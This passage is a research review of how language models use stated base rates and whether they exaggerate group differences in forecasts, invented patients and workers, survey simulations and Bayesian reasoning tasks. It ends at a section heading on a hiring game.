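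The instruction-tuned models in the census study were overconfident, but the base models that Cruz and colleagues tested, which have had no training to follow instructions, gave answer-letter probabilities too close to 50%. Developers of forecasting systems sometimes correct for this kind of hedging by multiplying the log-odds by a factor above 1. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that a factor of 1.73 made the forecasts slightly less accurate. A researcher should therefore estimate the slope for each model instead of assuming that it hedges.

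Stereotypes are harder to tell from ordinary errors in studies that compare a model with real statistics, because researchers can't swap the real rates between groups. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had four models invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 US occupations, and regressed the share of each sex and race on the real share. They interpreted the intercept as a uniform shift and a steep slope as exaggerated stereotypes. But always giving the most common answer would also steepen the slope, and would do so for any two categories, whether or not there is a stereotype about them. Two of the models made every worker in the typical occupation the same sex.

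### How the measurements mislead

A model may give the stated rate only partial weight. Suppose the prompt states a rate of 10% for each of two groups, but the model's own estimates are about 28% and 7%. If the model gives 70% of the weight, in log-odds, to the stated rate and the rest to its own estimate, it will answer 14% and 9%. The slope of its answers against the stated rates, in log-odds, would then be 0.7 for real groups but near 1 for invented ones, and the difference between group terms would be 30% of the gap between its own estimates. The researcher can collect those estimates in separate sessions and check them against real statistics. If they are accurate, the model has not followed the prompt, but it has not stereotyped anyone either.

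How a prompt words the rate also matters. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave 15 model configurations the same new information, either as something learned or as something "someone said". In 13 of them, the hearsay version moved the model's probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less.

A gap between groups can appear in a model's written probabilities but not in its token probabilities, or the reverse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked models to rate tweets in African American English and standard English versions of the same tweets. Some traits, such as intelligence, received similar scores in both dialects, but Llama 3.1 8B put more token probability on low scores for the African American English versions, so a group term would appear only in the token measure. Kim and Kang found that changing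 the text before an answer reversed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of 20 settings. The token measure is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and it is sensible to report both.

Log-odds also have a weakness, since they are infinite at 0% and 100%. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), a replication of experiments on Bayesian judgment, reports that 75% of GPT-4o's final probabilities and 89% of Claude's were 95% or higher. Nearly all the likelihood ratios implied by their answers were infinite. A researcher can limit forecasts to a range such as 0.5% to 99.5%, but should check that the result does not depend on the limits chosen.

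Rounding is a less dramatic problem and probably a more common one. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, how confident they were in their answers to test questions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. If forecasts behave the same way, a gap between 12% and 8% may disappear because both become 10%. A group label that shifts a forecast slightly may leave the rounded answer unchanged, or it may move it from 10% to 15%, a jump of 0.46 in log-odds. A cluster of answers at multiples of five is a sign of rounding. Stating many different base rates across the prompts helps, because the forecasts then sit at different distances from the points where rounding changes the answer.

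When one conversation contains several questions, a model's earlier answers may affect its later ones. A model that has just given 14% for an older worker may adjust its next answer to match, so it is safest to ask each question in a new session. If a prompt has to list several people, the researcher should rotate their order. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models judge job applicants, borrowers and patients who differed only in name. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured, or more. If an advantage stays with the same group when the list is reversed, it comes from the label rather than the position.

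Showing two people together can also change the size of a gap. When Kondapally and colleagues presented both versions of a tweet side by side, the average effect of dialect on DeepSeek-V3's ratings rose by 52%. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find a general effect of this kind. They tested an earlier report that models favour minority applicants when rating them separately but penalise some of them when ranking them together, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. When the applications were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them as ties. A side-by-side version of the 10% test could likewise make it obvious that only the label differs. Separate prompts are the better main measure, and if the group term changes with the format, part of it is due to the format.

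Refusals can hide a gap if the researcher drops them. In one configuration, Arnold and colleagues found that the model declined to assess 46% of players described as Black and 9% of those described as white, yet when it did assess players, its answers showed slightly more trust in the Black players. Two signs of a hidden gap are unequal numbers of usable answers across groups and a spike at exactly 50%, which a model may give instead of refusing openly. When the stated rate is 10%, an answer of 50% departs from it by +2.20 in log-odds, so one such answer in twenty raises a group's average departure by 0.11. Researchers should analyse refusal rates separately and report a range for the gap under the most and least favourable assumptions about the missing answers.

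Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, point out that names signaling race also signal class and familiarity, and that no test based on names can fully separate the three. An individual name can also have its own effect on forecasts. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of emergency triage, checks for this by swapping names within one race and sex, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. If forecasts vary as much between names within a group as they do between groups, the gap between groups may come from the particular names.

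The swapped-rate test needs explicit labels because the stated rate has to belong to a named group, but models can then recognise the test. When asked to say in their own words what a request was for, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study identified transparent comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A model that shows no group term with explicit labels may still respond to names or dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that, on otherwise identical prompts, some cues made GPT-5.2's legal advice look more favourable to Black users and others made it look less favourable.

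### How many answers are enough

Models can give different answers to the same prompt. Bellibatlu and M. (2026), in *Instability Floors*, reran the same prompts with a clinical AI agent and found that its action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Harmless rewording can also change answers. *Compared to What?* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, which changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%.

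The share of answers that change is also an insensitive measure. Bellibatlu and M. show that, for a yes-or-no action, a real difference between groups raises this share by only the square of that difference. If a model recommends treatment 10 percentage points more often for one group, the share of changed answers rises by only one percentage point. The signed difference in recommendation rates shows the full 10 points, and the group term in the regression also keeps the sign.

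Smaller effects require more answers to detect. If repeated forecasts scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, about 16 answers per group give an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. An effect of 0.1 requires about 400 per group. The answers should cover many wordings and outcomes, because 400 answers to one prompt are weak evidence about any other.

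A finding of no difference also needs a margin of error. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared patients of different races and sexes using the same medical case and random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Pain ratings matched to within one point on a ten-point scale, but in the first of their two studies they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

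Planting a known bias in the data can show what a test is able to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.10, which their test measured as 0.48 and 0.08. The margin of error for the smaller one included zero, so the test could miss an effect of that size. When they reworded the instructions, a racial gap of 0.32 rating points seemed to appear, but the names for the two groups had been attached to different applications. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01.

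## Do models exaggerate group differences when no base rate is given?

A model that gives a stated rate only partial weight bases the rest of its forecast on its own estimates, so their accuracy matters. Researchers have compared what models imply about whole groups with opinion surveys, health statistics and labour statistics. The models often overstate real differences, and the evidence for this is clearest on political questions. But they also leave out some real differences, and some of the widest gaps between groups in their answers hardly exist among people.

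### How far apart models place the parties

The most direct test of the kernel-of-truth model is *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025). It uses ten questions, on subjects such as health insurance, defence spending and abortion, from the American election survey that Bordalo and colleagues had used to study people. Nearly all the questions have a seven-point scale, which the researchers arranged so that higher numbers meant more Republican positions. Six models placed each party on each scale 20 times. Each party's true position is the average position of people who identified with it.

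The size of the exaggeration is γ (gamma), which comes from the formula

believed Republican average = true Republican average + γ × (true Republican average − true Democratic average)

A γ of 0 means the model places Republicans accurately. A γ of 1 means it places them too far from Democrats by an amount equal to the true gap between the parties, and a negative γ means it places them too close. On health insurance, for example, where 7 stands for a fully private system, Republicans averaged 4.9 and Democrats 3.1, a gap of 1.8 points. Survey respondents put the Republican Party at 5.13, for a γ of 0.13. GPT-3.5 put it at 6.9, for a γ of 1.11. It also put the Democrats at 2.3, so it placed the parties 4.6 points apart.

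The table gives the average γ for the election survey and for a questionnaire about moral values.

| | Election survey | Moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| People | 0.44 | no data |

On the election survey, people's average γ overstates how much they exaggerated. Calculating γ involves dividing by the true gap, so one question with a tiny gap can have a large effect on the average. Republicans and Democrats differed by only 0.27 points on women's role in society, and people's γ for that question was 3.26. Without that question, their average falls from 0.44 to 0.13. People's median γ across the ten questions is 0.12, while the medians for the four models with a breakdown by question range from 0.56 to 1.48.

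The models placed parties, but the true figures came from voters, as in Bordalo and colleagues' analysis. This mismatch can't explain why models exaggerated more than people, because the people placed parties too. Dates are a bigger problem, because the survey figures pool several decades of respondents, each judging the parties of the day, but the prompts gave no year. American parties have moved apart over those decades, so a model that described today's parties accurately would appear to exaggerate.

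One sign of representativeness is that GPT-3.5 made a larger error where the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats is not also Republicans' most common answer. On defence spending, their most common answer is 4 and their most distinctive is 6, and GPT-3.5 placed them 2.01 points too high. On the general liberal-to-conservative scale, the two answers are the same, and GPT-3.5 placed them 0.89 points too high. Three other models also made larger errors on defence spending, but this comparison covers only two questions.

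On the moral questionnaire, the results varied by moral value. GPT-4's γ was 2.14 for loyalty and 1.25 for respect for authority, which earlier research associates with Republicans. It was −0.49 for fairness and −0.44 for avoiding harm, so GPT-4 placed Republicans closer to Democrats on these two values than they are.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three corrective prompts. One warned the model about the tendency to overrate distinctive traits, another asked for reasons, and the third showed the model its first answer with the warning and asked for a revision. They scored the results with a different measure, κ (kappa). To calculate it, they took the position that most distinguishes Republicans in the model's answers and divided the share of answers that put Republicans there by the share that put Democrats there. They then divided that ratio by the true share of Republicans who hold the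 position. On the election questions, GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to between 25 and 33. Qwen2.5's hardly moved from 11, and Llama 3 8B's rose under two of the three prompts.

The large falls in κ are weaker evidence than they look, because κ depends on how many times a model answers. The ratio would be infinite if no answer put Democrats at the chosen position, so the researchers added one imaginary answer to every position on the scale. With this addition, when every answer puts Republicans at one position and none puts Democrats there, the ratio is 21 for 20 answers per party and 6 for 5 answers per party. On four of the ten questions, the warning reduced GPT-4's κ by a factor of 3.5, which is 21 divided by 6. The same drop would appear if GPT-4 had answered as before, but only five times per party.

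### Typical patients and typical workers

The race and sex of patients that a model invents can be compared with those of real patients. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 patient descriptions for each of 18 diagnoses. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. GPT-4 made 966 of the 1,000 patients Black, and 81% of them Black women. Among patients with rheumatoid arthritis whose sex it mentioned, 97% were women. Hispanic and Asian patients generally appeared less often than in real cases, except in hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they appeared more often.

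Newer models did worse than GPT-4 on race. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025, and collected 36,000 descriptions. Across the 18 conditions, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by a median of 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. Errors of more than 20 points on sex were no more frequent than GPT-4's, occurring in 10 conditions for o3-mini and 12 for each of the other two models.

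Reasoning may add to the exaggeration. In a sample of 20 descriptions, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning about the patient's race or sex included claims that a disease was more common in some group, but no figures. This evidence is only suggestive, because Docking and colleagues did not test the same model with and without reasoning, and took GPT-4's results from the earlier study.

These figures give the share of patients who belong to a group, while a forecast depends on the share of the group who become patients. Bayes' rule connects the two. If 40% of real patients with a disease are Black but 60% of a model's invented patients are, the odds that a patient is Black rise from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. The model therefore implies that the disease rate among Black people, relative to everyone else, is 2.25 times the real figure, whatever the size of the Black population. Giving a share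 of 95% when the real one is 75% is also an error of 20 percentage points, but it would multiply the relative rate by more than six.

*Cross-Care*, an earlier study by Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), looked for the source of such associations in training text. It searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text for training language models, and counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for racial and ethnic groups. Words for White people appeared most often for 87 of the diseases. The researchers also recorded the probability that various models assigned to sentences stating that patients with a disease usually belong to a given group. For the 15 diseases with suitable official statistics, they compared the models' ranking of groups with the ranking by true prevalence. The median rank correlation was −0.05, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order),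 and no model exceeded 0.35.

This comparison also mixes each group's share of patients with its rate of disease, so a poor score doesn't necessarily show that a model knows nothing about the real rates. In a mostly white country, most patients with a disease can be white even if Indigenous people have the highest rate of it. A model could therefore be right to rate "usually white" as the most likely sentence and still score badly. The text counts are also unreliable because they include phrases such as "white blood cells". The measure can't detect exaggeration because it uses only the order of the groups.

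A model asked to invent a patient only has to give one plausible example, so it might write about a woman every time even if it accurately estimates that 60% of patients are women. The 97% for rheumatoid arthritis could therefore reflect a tendency to choose the typical case, and be weak evidence of the model's estimate of the true share.

Van der Linden and colleagues' audit of invented workers shows how strong this preference can be. In the median occupation, GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same sex, and Gemini 2.5 gave 89%. On average, Gemini's workers were almost as racially diverse as the real workforce, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

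The table gives the audit's uniform shift and slope for each group, with the four models together. A slope above 1 means the models exaggerated the differences between occupations.

| Group | Shift at the median occupation (percentage points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| White | −32.1 | 2.13 |
| Hispanic | +9.4 | 1.43 |
| Asian | +3.4 | 3.10 |
| Black | −10.8 | 0.11 |

The models overstated differences between occupations most for Asian workers, whose share of biologists Mistral put 87 points too high. The models understated the share of white workers overall but still exaggerated how much it differed between occupations. For women, every model exaggerated the differences only slightly, with slopes just above 1. Three models also added 7 to 11 points to women's share across occupations, while Gemini subtracted about 8.

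### Real differences that disappear

The models left Black workers out of most occupations, apart from a few such as security guard and bus driver. The slope of 0.11 for Black workers means that their share hardly varied from one job to another, but it doesn't show that the models avoided stereotypes. The slope has to be read together with the shift, because a group missing from most jobs leaves little difference between jobs to exaggerate. The models also left out nearly all workers of more than one race. By the audit's reading of the official figures, these workers make up about a third of cooks, but the models invented effectively none.

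A model can exaggerate group differences in who does a job while leaving out differences in pay. In the same audit, men actually earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the occupations with enough data to compare, but the median gap was zero for three of the four models and $750 for Gemini. Male software developers, for instance, earn about $14,000 more than female ones, but three models gave both the same salary.

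Models sometimes even reverse a difference. In 27 of 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the workers the model invented were of the sex that is the minority in that occupation, and 20 of those reversals made women the majority. Women are 23% of chefs, but all four models made them a majority. They are 20% of software developers, but 85% of the ones Gemini invented. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that training for diversity overcorrected the models, which is plausible but untested. An instruction can have that effect. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it wrote too many female and Black patients for every disease. Asking it to consider how common each disease was in different groups barely changed the results.

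Language models can both erase and exaggerate group differences in political affiliation. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025), four models wrote profiles of people from stated groups. GPT-4o mini made 96% of white people and 100% of Black people liberal, which removes most of the real difference between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B also made nearly everyone liberal, whatever their race. But when the prompt specified a Baby Boomer, Claude made 90% of the profiles conservative and Llama made all of them conservative. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 50 profiles per group, but the difference between the race and Baby Boomer results is too large to be due to sampling error.

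### Gaps that people hardly have

The kernel-of-truth model applies only where groups really differ, but some of the starkest results come from questions on which they differ very little. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the age, sex, politics and other characteristics of real respondents to a US survey and a survey of 63 countries, and asked how each person would answer the survey questions. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama.

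η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. On a US question about whether it is better for a man to work and a woman to look after the home, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers and 60–69% of the variation in models' answers. On confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to about 67% in a model. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

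Those are extreme cases. On the US survey, the median excess in η² was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Some of that could be chance, because small samples inflate η². With seven political categories and about 100 respondents per question, roughly the numbers here, random answers would produce an η² of about 6% on average, which is far too low for chance to explain the 60–69%.

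The researchers also compared the widest gap between any two groups. For Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the US survey and 2.5 times on the international one. On one international question, about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the gap between education levels was less than 5 points among people and 74 points in a model's answers (95% interval 60 to 86). If two groups had true shares on either side of 50%, the kernel-of-truth formula would need a θ of about 9 to turn a 5-point gap into a 74-point one. Most effects in the psychology of stereotypes are far smaller, so something other than ordinary exaggeration is probably involved.

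Using a larger model did not reduce the exaggeration. When the prompt asked for a probability for each answer, Sonnet 4.6 had a median excess of 10 points on the US survey, compared with 6 for the smaller Haiku 4.5. With the same prompt, all four models came close to the overall distribution of Americans' answers, so checking only that distribution would not have revealed the exaggerated group differences.

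In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) chose material that produces almost no group differences. They showed people abstract art and inkblots and collected words for what they saw. Other participants and GPT-4o mini predicted the words that a member of some group, such as a Republican or an introvert, would choose. GPT-4o mini then tried to identify the group from the words alone. It could not tell Republicans' own words from Democrats' (49% correct), but it was right 65% of the time on people's predictions and 90% of the time on its own.

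But when GPT-4o mini described the images in the role of a Republican or a Democrat, the two sets of descriptions were almost impossible to tell apart, with an accuracy of 51%. The wide gap appeared only when the prompt asked about the group. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination" because the predictions matched neither real differences between people nor the model's own answers in each role. The 90% figure may be inflated, since a model should find its own stereotypes easy to recognise, but accuracy was still 84% with Llama 3.2 as the judge.

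### Why the measures disagree

These studies use the word "exaggeration" for several different quantities.

| Study | What the model produced | Measure of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Jeoung and colleagues | Positions of two parties | Error as a multiple of the true gap (γ) |
| Zack and colleagues; Docking and colleagues | Invented patients | Each group's share of patients, against the real share |
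| Chen, Gallifant and colleagues | Probabilities of sentences | Order of groups, against the true order |
| van der Linden and colleagues | Invented workers | Shift and slope across occupations |
| Wang and colleagues | Invented profiles | Share with each affiliation, against the real share |
| Chen, Zhu and Zheng | Survey answers for described people | Variation explained by group (η²) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Words for ambiguous images | How often a classifier identifies the group |

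η² can indicate exaggeration even when the group averages are exactly right. Suppose two equal groups average 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5. The variance between the groups is 0.25 and the variance within them is 2.25, so η² is 0.25/2.50, or 10%. Suppose a model reproduces both averages exactly but gives nearly the same answer for everyone in a group, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The variance within groups falls to 0.16, and η² rises to 61%. This increase is as large as the one on gender roles, although the gap between the group averages is unchanged.

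On this measure, a model can overstate how alike a group's members are without overstating how far apart the groups are. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also found wider gaps between groups, so uniformity within groups does not fully explain their results. An overstated gap changes the forecast for a group when nothing else is known about its members. Overstated uniformity does not change that forecast, but it could lead a model to give too little weight to facts about a particular person.

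Ratings and free descriptions can also give different results. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, had GPT-3.5 list the characteristics that American culture associates with various groups. When the lists mentioned competence, they were about equally favourable to blue-collar and white-collar workers, but they mentioned it much more often for white-collar workers. A study could therefore find a small or a large difference between the two groups, depending on whether it scored how competent each group seemed or counted words about competence.

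None of these studies directly asked a model what percentage of a group has a disease, defaults on a loan or loses a job. That percentage is the model's most direct alternative to a rate stated in a prompt, and invented patients or party positions reveal it only indirectly. Asking for the percentage in some sessions and for an invented person in others would show how much of the apparent exaggeration comes from the model choosing a typical example.

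## What do models do when the base rate is in the prompt?

The most direct test would tell a model how common an outcome is in a named social group, then ask for one member's risk. No published study seems to have done this. Some of the closest studies give the model a rate for something else, such as the number of engineers in a sample. Others concern social groups but leave the model to supply the rates or work them out from examples.

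For the simplest prompt, where the right forecast is the group's own rate, there is no direct evidence that models forecast above or below that rate. Large departures seem unlikely in written answers, because current models can easily copy a figure like 12% from a prompt. Token probabilities are harder to predict, since in older models they did not match the stated proportions of marbles in a bag. Prompts about real applicants or patients rarely give only the rate. They also describe the person, so the forecast also depends on how much weight the model gives that description.

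### A stated rate and a description

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on the lawyer-engineer problem. Each prompt asked how likely Jack, who loves mathematical puzzles, was to be an engineer if his description came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and how likely if it came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Each model answered 100 times. The researchers classed an answer as rational if it fitted Bayes' rule, human-like if it repeated the usual human mistake, and "other" if it did neither.

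GPT-4 (2023), Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) and Llama 3 70B (2024) gave the rational answer every time. Claude 3 Opus (2024) never did. It repeated the human mistake in 10% of its answers, and the other 90% matched neither the rational answer nor the human mistake.

One of the ten questions about beliefs tested for base-rate neglect, and others tested for mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy. Across all ten, the large models of 2023 and 2024 were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than their predecessors, and about 24 points more likely than smaller models of their own generation. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

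These scores probably make the models look better than they are. Psychologists have been reprinting the sketch of Jack since 1973, so a model may have learned the answer along with the question. Each prompt also contained both sets of numbers, which makes it obvious what should change, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's participants saw only one set. The task also differs from forecasting job loss, because the model has to guess Jack's group from his traits, while a forecaster starts from the group and estimates an outcome. A stereotype could still affect the forecasts of a model that does the first task correctly.

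None of the twelve was a reasoning model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps. However, Bini and colleagues asked each model to label its answer as intuition or calculation. On separate questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, answers labelled as calculation were rational about 40 percentage points more often than those labelled as intuition, but a model's label is weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

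Larger collections of bias tests are less informative about base rates. Huang and colleagues included base-rate problems in the tests they gave to GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024. Their main score for judgment combines these problems with tests of anchoring (being drawn towards an irrelevant number), sunk costs and preference for the status quo. A biasing cue moved the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the effect of base rates alone could be large or absent.

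*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a stereotyping test that gives no base rate. The model picks a characteristic of a group twice, once with the group unnamed and once with it identified, for example, as Muslims. The test counts a switch from an untypical characteristic to a stereotypical one as stereotyping. But learning which group it is can justify a different answer. For example, someone who learns that a group consists of Floridians should raise their estimate of its average age. Without a base rate to compare the answer with, the test cannot distinguish a stereotype from a correct use of information.

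More recent models also combine evidence sensibly when the subject is not a social group. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), models read the evidence from historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey in three instalments and updated their belief in the defendant's guilt. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Without special instructions, the larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with those calculated from Bayes' rule, and the smaller models' beliefs correlated less. The calculation relied on another model's ratings of the strength of each piece of evidence, so some of the mismatch may come from the ratings.

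Cheng and colleagues also told the models to follow other rules, including a version of Grether's formula that produces base-rate neglect by giving too little weight to the starting odds. Large models could roughly follow this formula. Base-rate neglect in a model therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a result from one wording may not hold for another.

### How strong can a description be?

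Researchers often make the stated rate far more lopsided than 70 to 30. A typical item says that a study contains 995 politicians and 5 nurses and that person "L" is kind, then asks whether L is more likely to be a politician or a nurse. The answer depends on how much more common kindness is among nurses than among politicians, which nobody has measured.

In *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B rate from 0 to 100 how well each of 66 adjectives described the typical member of each of 58 groups, mainly occupations. On a sample of 100 group-adjective pairs, GPT-4's ratings predicted the average human rating about as well as the pooled ratings of four or five people did. Llama's did about as well as those of two or three people. The researchers divide each rating by 100 and treat the result as the share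 of the group with the trait, so dividing one group's rating by another's for the same adjective gives a likelihood ratio.

By GPT-4's ratings, no adjective is strong enough to outweigh a base rate of 995 to 5. The odds against L being a nurse start at 199 to 1. The ratings run from 7.4 to 99.8, so the largest possible likelihood ratio is about 13.5, which would raise the probability of the rare group to only 6%. Yet most people choose the rare group in a similar problem with 996 lawyers and 4 engineers.

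In this study, models only supplied ratings and people did the base-rate task, so it doesn't test base-rate neglect in models. It provides more than 100,000 new items that a model is less likely to have memorised than the sketch of Jack. Testing social stereotypes with them would require adding social groups, because Beucler and colleagues removed men, women, rich people and poor people from the list. These groups overlap with occupations, so it makes no sense to ask whether someone is more likely to be a man or a doctor. The ratings also can't be used as facts about the world, because the researchers instructed the models to reproduce common stereotypes, even unfounded ones.

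### Doctors and nurses

The most detailed study of gender and Bayesian reasoning in language models gives the models no base rates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, by Nykko Vitali and Mahzarin Banaji, repeats experiments that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji ran on people and published in 2019 as *People make the same Bayesian judgment they criticize in others*. It tests GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025).

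In the first experiment, the prompt describes a man and a woman who work at the same American hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, without specifying which is which. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, then estimates the chances again after reading that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) recently performed surgery. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses of that sex perform surgery. Each model completed 420 sessions, and 294 people had answered the same questions in the original experiment.

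The model supplied the starting probability, the two surgery rates and the final probability. Bayes' rule can therefore show whether its answers are consistent with each other, but the experiment cannot show whether the model would have used a rate supplied by someone else.

Both people and models gave final answers close to what their own earlier figures implied, but for different reasons. People thought that a few nurses perform surgery, while the models put the share at exactly 0% in 99–100% of sessions. If no nurse performs surgery, whoever performed it must be the doctor, so the final probability should be 100% whatever the starting one was.

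A surgery rate of 0% for nurses makes the test nearly useless for detecting base-rate neglect in these models. Claude's median initial estimate was a 67% chance that the man was the doctor, and GPT-4o's was 73%. If Claude had estimated that surgery was ten times as common among doctors as among nurses, it should then have given a 95% probability that a man who had performed surgery was the doctor, but only 83% for a woman. With a rate of 0% for nurses, both figures are 100%, so a model that ignored its initial estimate would get the same score as one that used it.

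The starting estimates also did not necessarily exaggerate the difference between men and women. In a workforce where 60% of doctors are men and 85% of nurses are women, the odds that the man is the doctor and the woman is the nurse are 0.60 × 0.85 to 0.40 × 0.15, or 8.5 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. Both models' answers were well below that, and an estimate of 67% would understate the difference in such a workforce.

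The order of the questions had a large effect. Claude's final probability was 100% in all 210 sessions when it gave the surgery rates first, and the median was 95% when it gave them last. GPT-4o showed a similar effect, and people showed a smaller one. Claude's answers became consistent once it had written that nurses do not perform surgery, which suggests that stating the evidence before the forecast can help a model use it. But if the model wrongly states a rate of 0%, that error dominates all its later answers.

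### Condemning someone else's inference

Cao and colleagues also asked people to judge "Person X", who has heard that a man and a woman both performed surgery and says the man is more likely to be a doctor. Of 199 people, 93% thought the two were equally likely to be doctors. They rated Person X as unfair and unintelligent, and often used the word "sexist". GPT-4o and Claude chose "equally likely" in all 210 of their responses each, and also rated Person X poorly.

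In the key experiment, each participant did both tasks. They first estimated whether a man or a woman was the pilot rather than the flight attendant, knowing that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. After some trivia questions, they rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent Person X's remark about the doctors was, from 1 (least) to 7 (most). Vitali and Banaji ran this 840 times per model. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, while GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four scales and Claude's was 1. Claude gave the remark a 1 for fairness and justice in every session.

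The judgments also affected how much money one model shared. When given imaginary money to share with Person X, Claude gave nothing if Person X favoured the man and 15 cents if Person X called the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave 14 or 15 cents in both cases.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models used the fact that men and women hold different jobs and then condemned someone else for using it. The charge applies better to people than to the models. People believed that some nurses perform surgery, so by their own estimates the man was more likely to be a doctor. In the first experiment, the models had estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes both the man and the woman certain to be doctors. On that assumption, Person X is wrong and a low accuracy rating is reasonable.

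That defence does not apply to the other occupations in the series, which were butchers carving a pig, firefighters putting out a fire and construction workers pouring concrete. People outside those jobs sometimes do these things, so the larger number of men in the jobs is relevant. Human participants disapproved less strongly in these cases, and their disapproval was not statistically significant for construction workers. Both models' answers condemned Person X in all three cases.

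A model's evaluation of a forecast can therefore be inconsistent with the forecast it would make itself. If a hospital or lender used one model to review another's risk estimates, the reviewing model might reject a well-supported estimate because it mentions sex. A model's statements about stereotyping may also be a poor predictor of its forecasts.

### Counting cases

A prompt can give a base rate indirectly, as a list of cases to count. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), nine models read 39 statements about what members of two animal communities had done. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so 69% of the deeds were good in each. Each model then had to choose a teammate from one of the communities.

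People chose the smaller community slightly less than half the time, a difference that was not significant at the 1% level. Most of the models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, chose it significantly less often. Mai and colleagues interpret this as an illusory correlation, in which a group seems better because it has more good deeds, even though the proportion of good deeds is the same in both groups.

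However, a careful statistician might also choose the larger community. Someone who starts by treating every rate of good deeds from 0% to 100% as equally likely should expect the next deed to be good with a probability of 67.9% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller, because 26 cases are better evidence than 13. When models have to choose one community, even this small difference can lead to the same choice every time. Mai and colleagues also discarded answers that made no explicit choice, although "there is no reason to prefer either" is a good answer. Asking for the percentage of good deeds in each community would have been a better test of whether the models' estimates differed.

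### The hiring game

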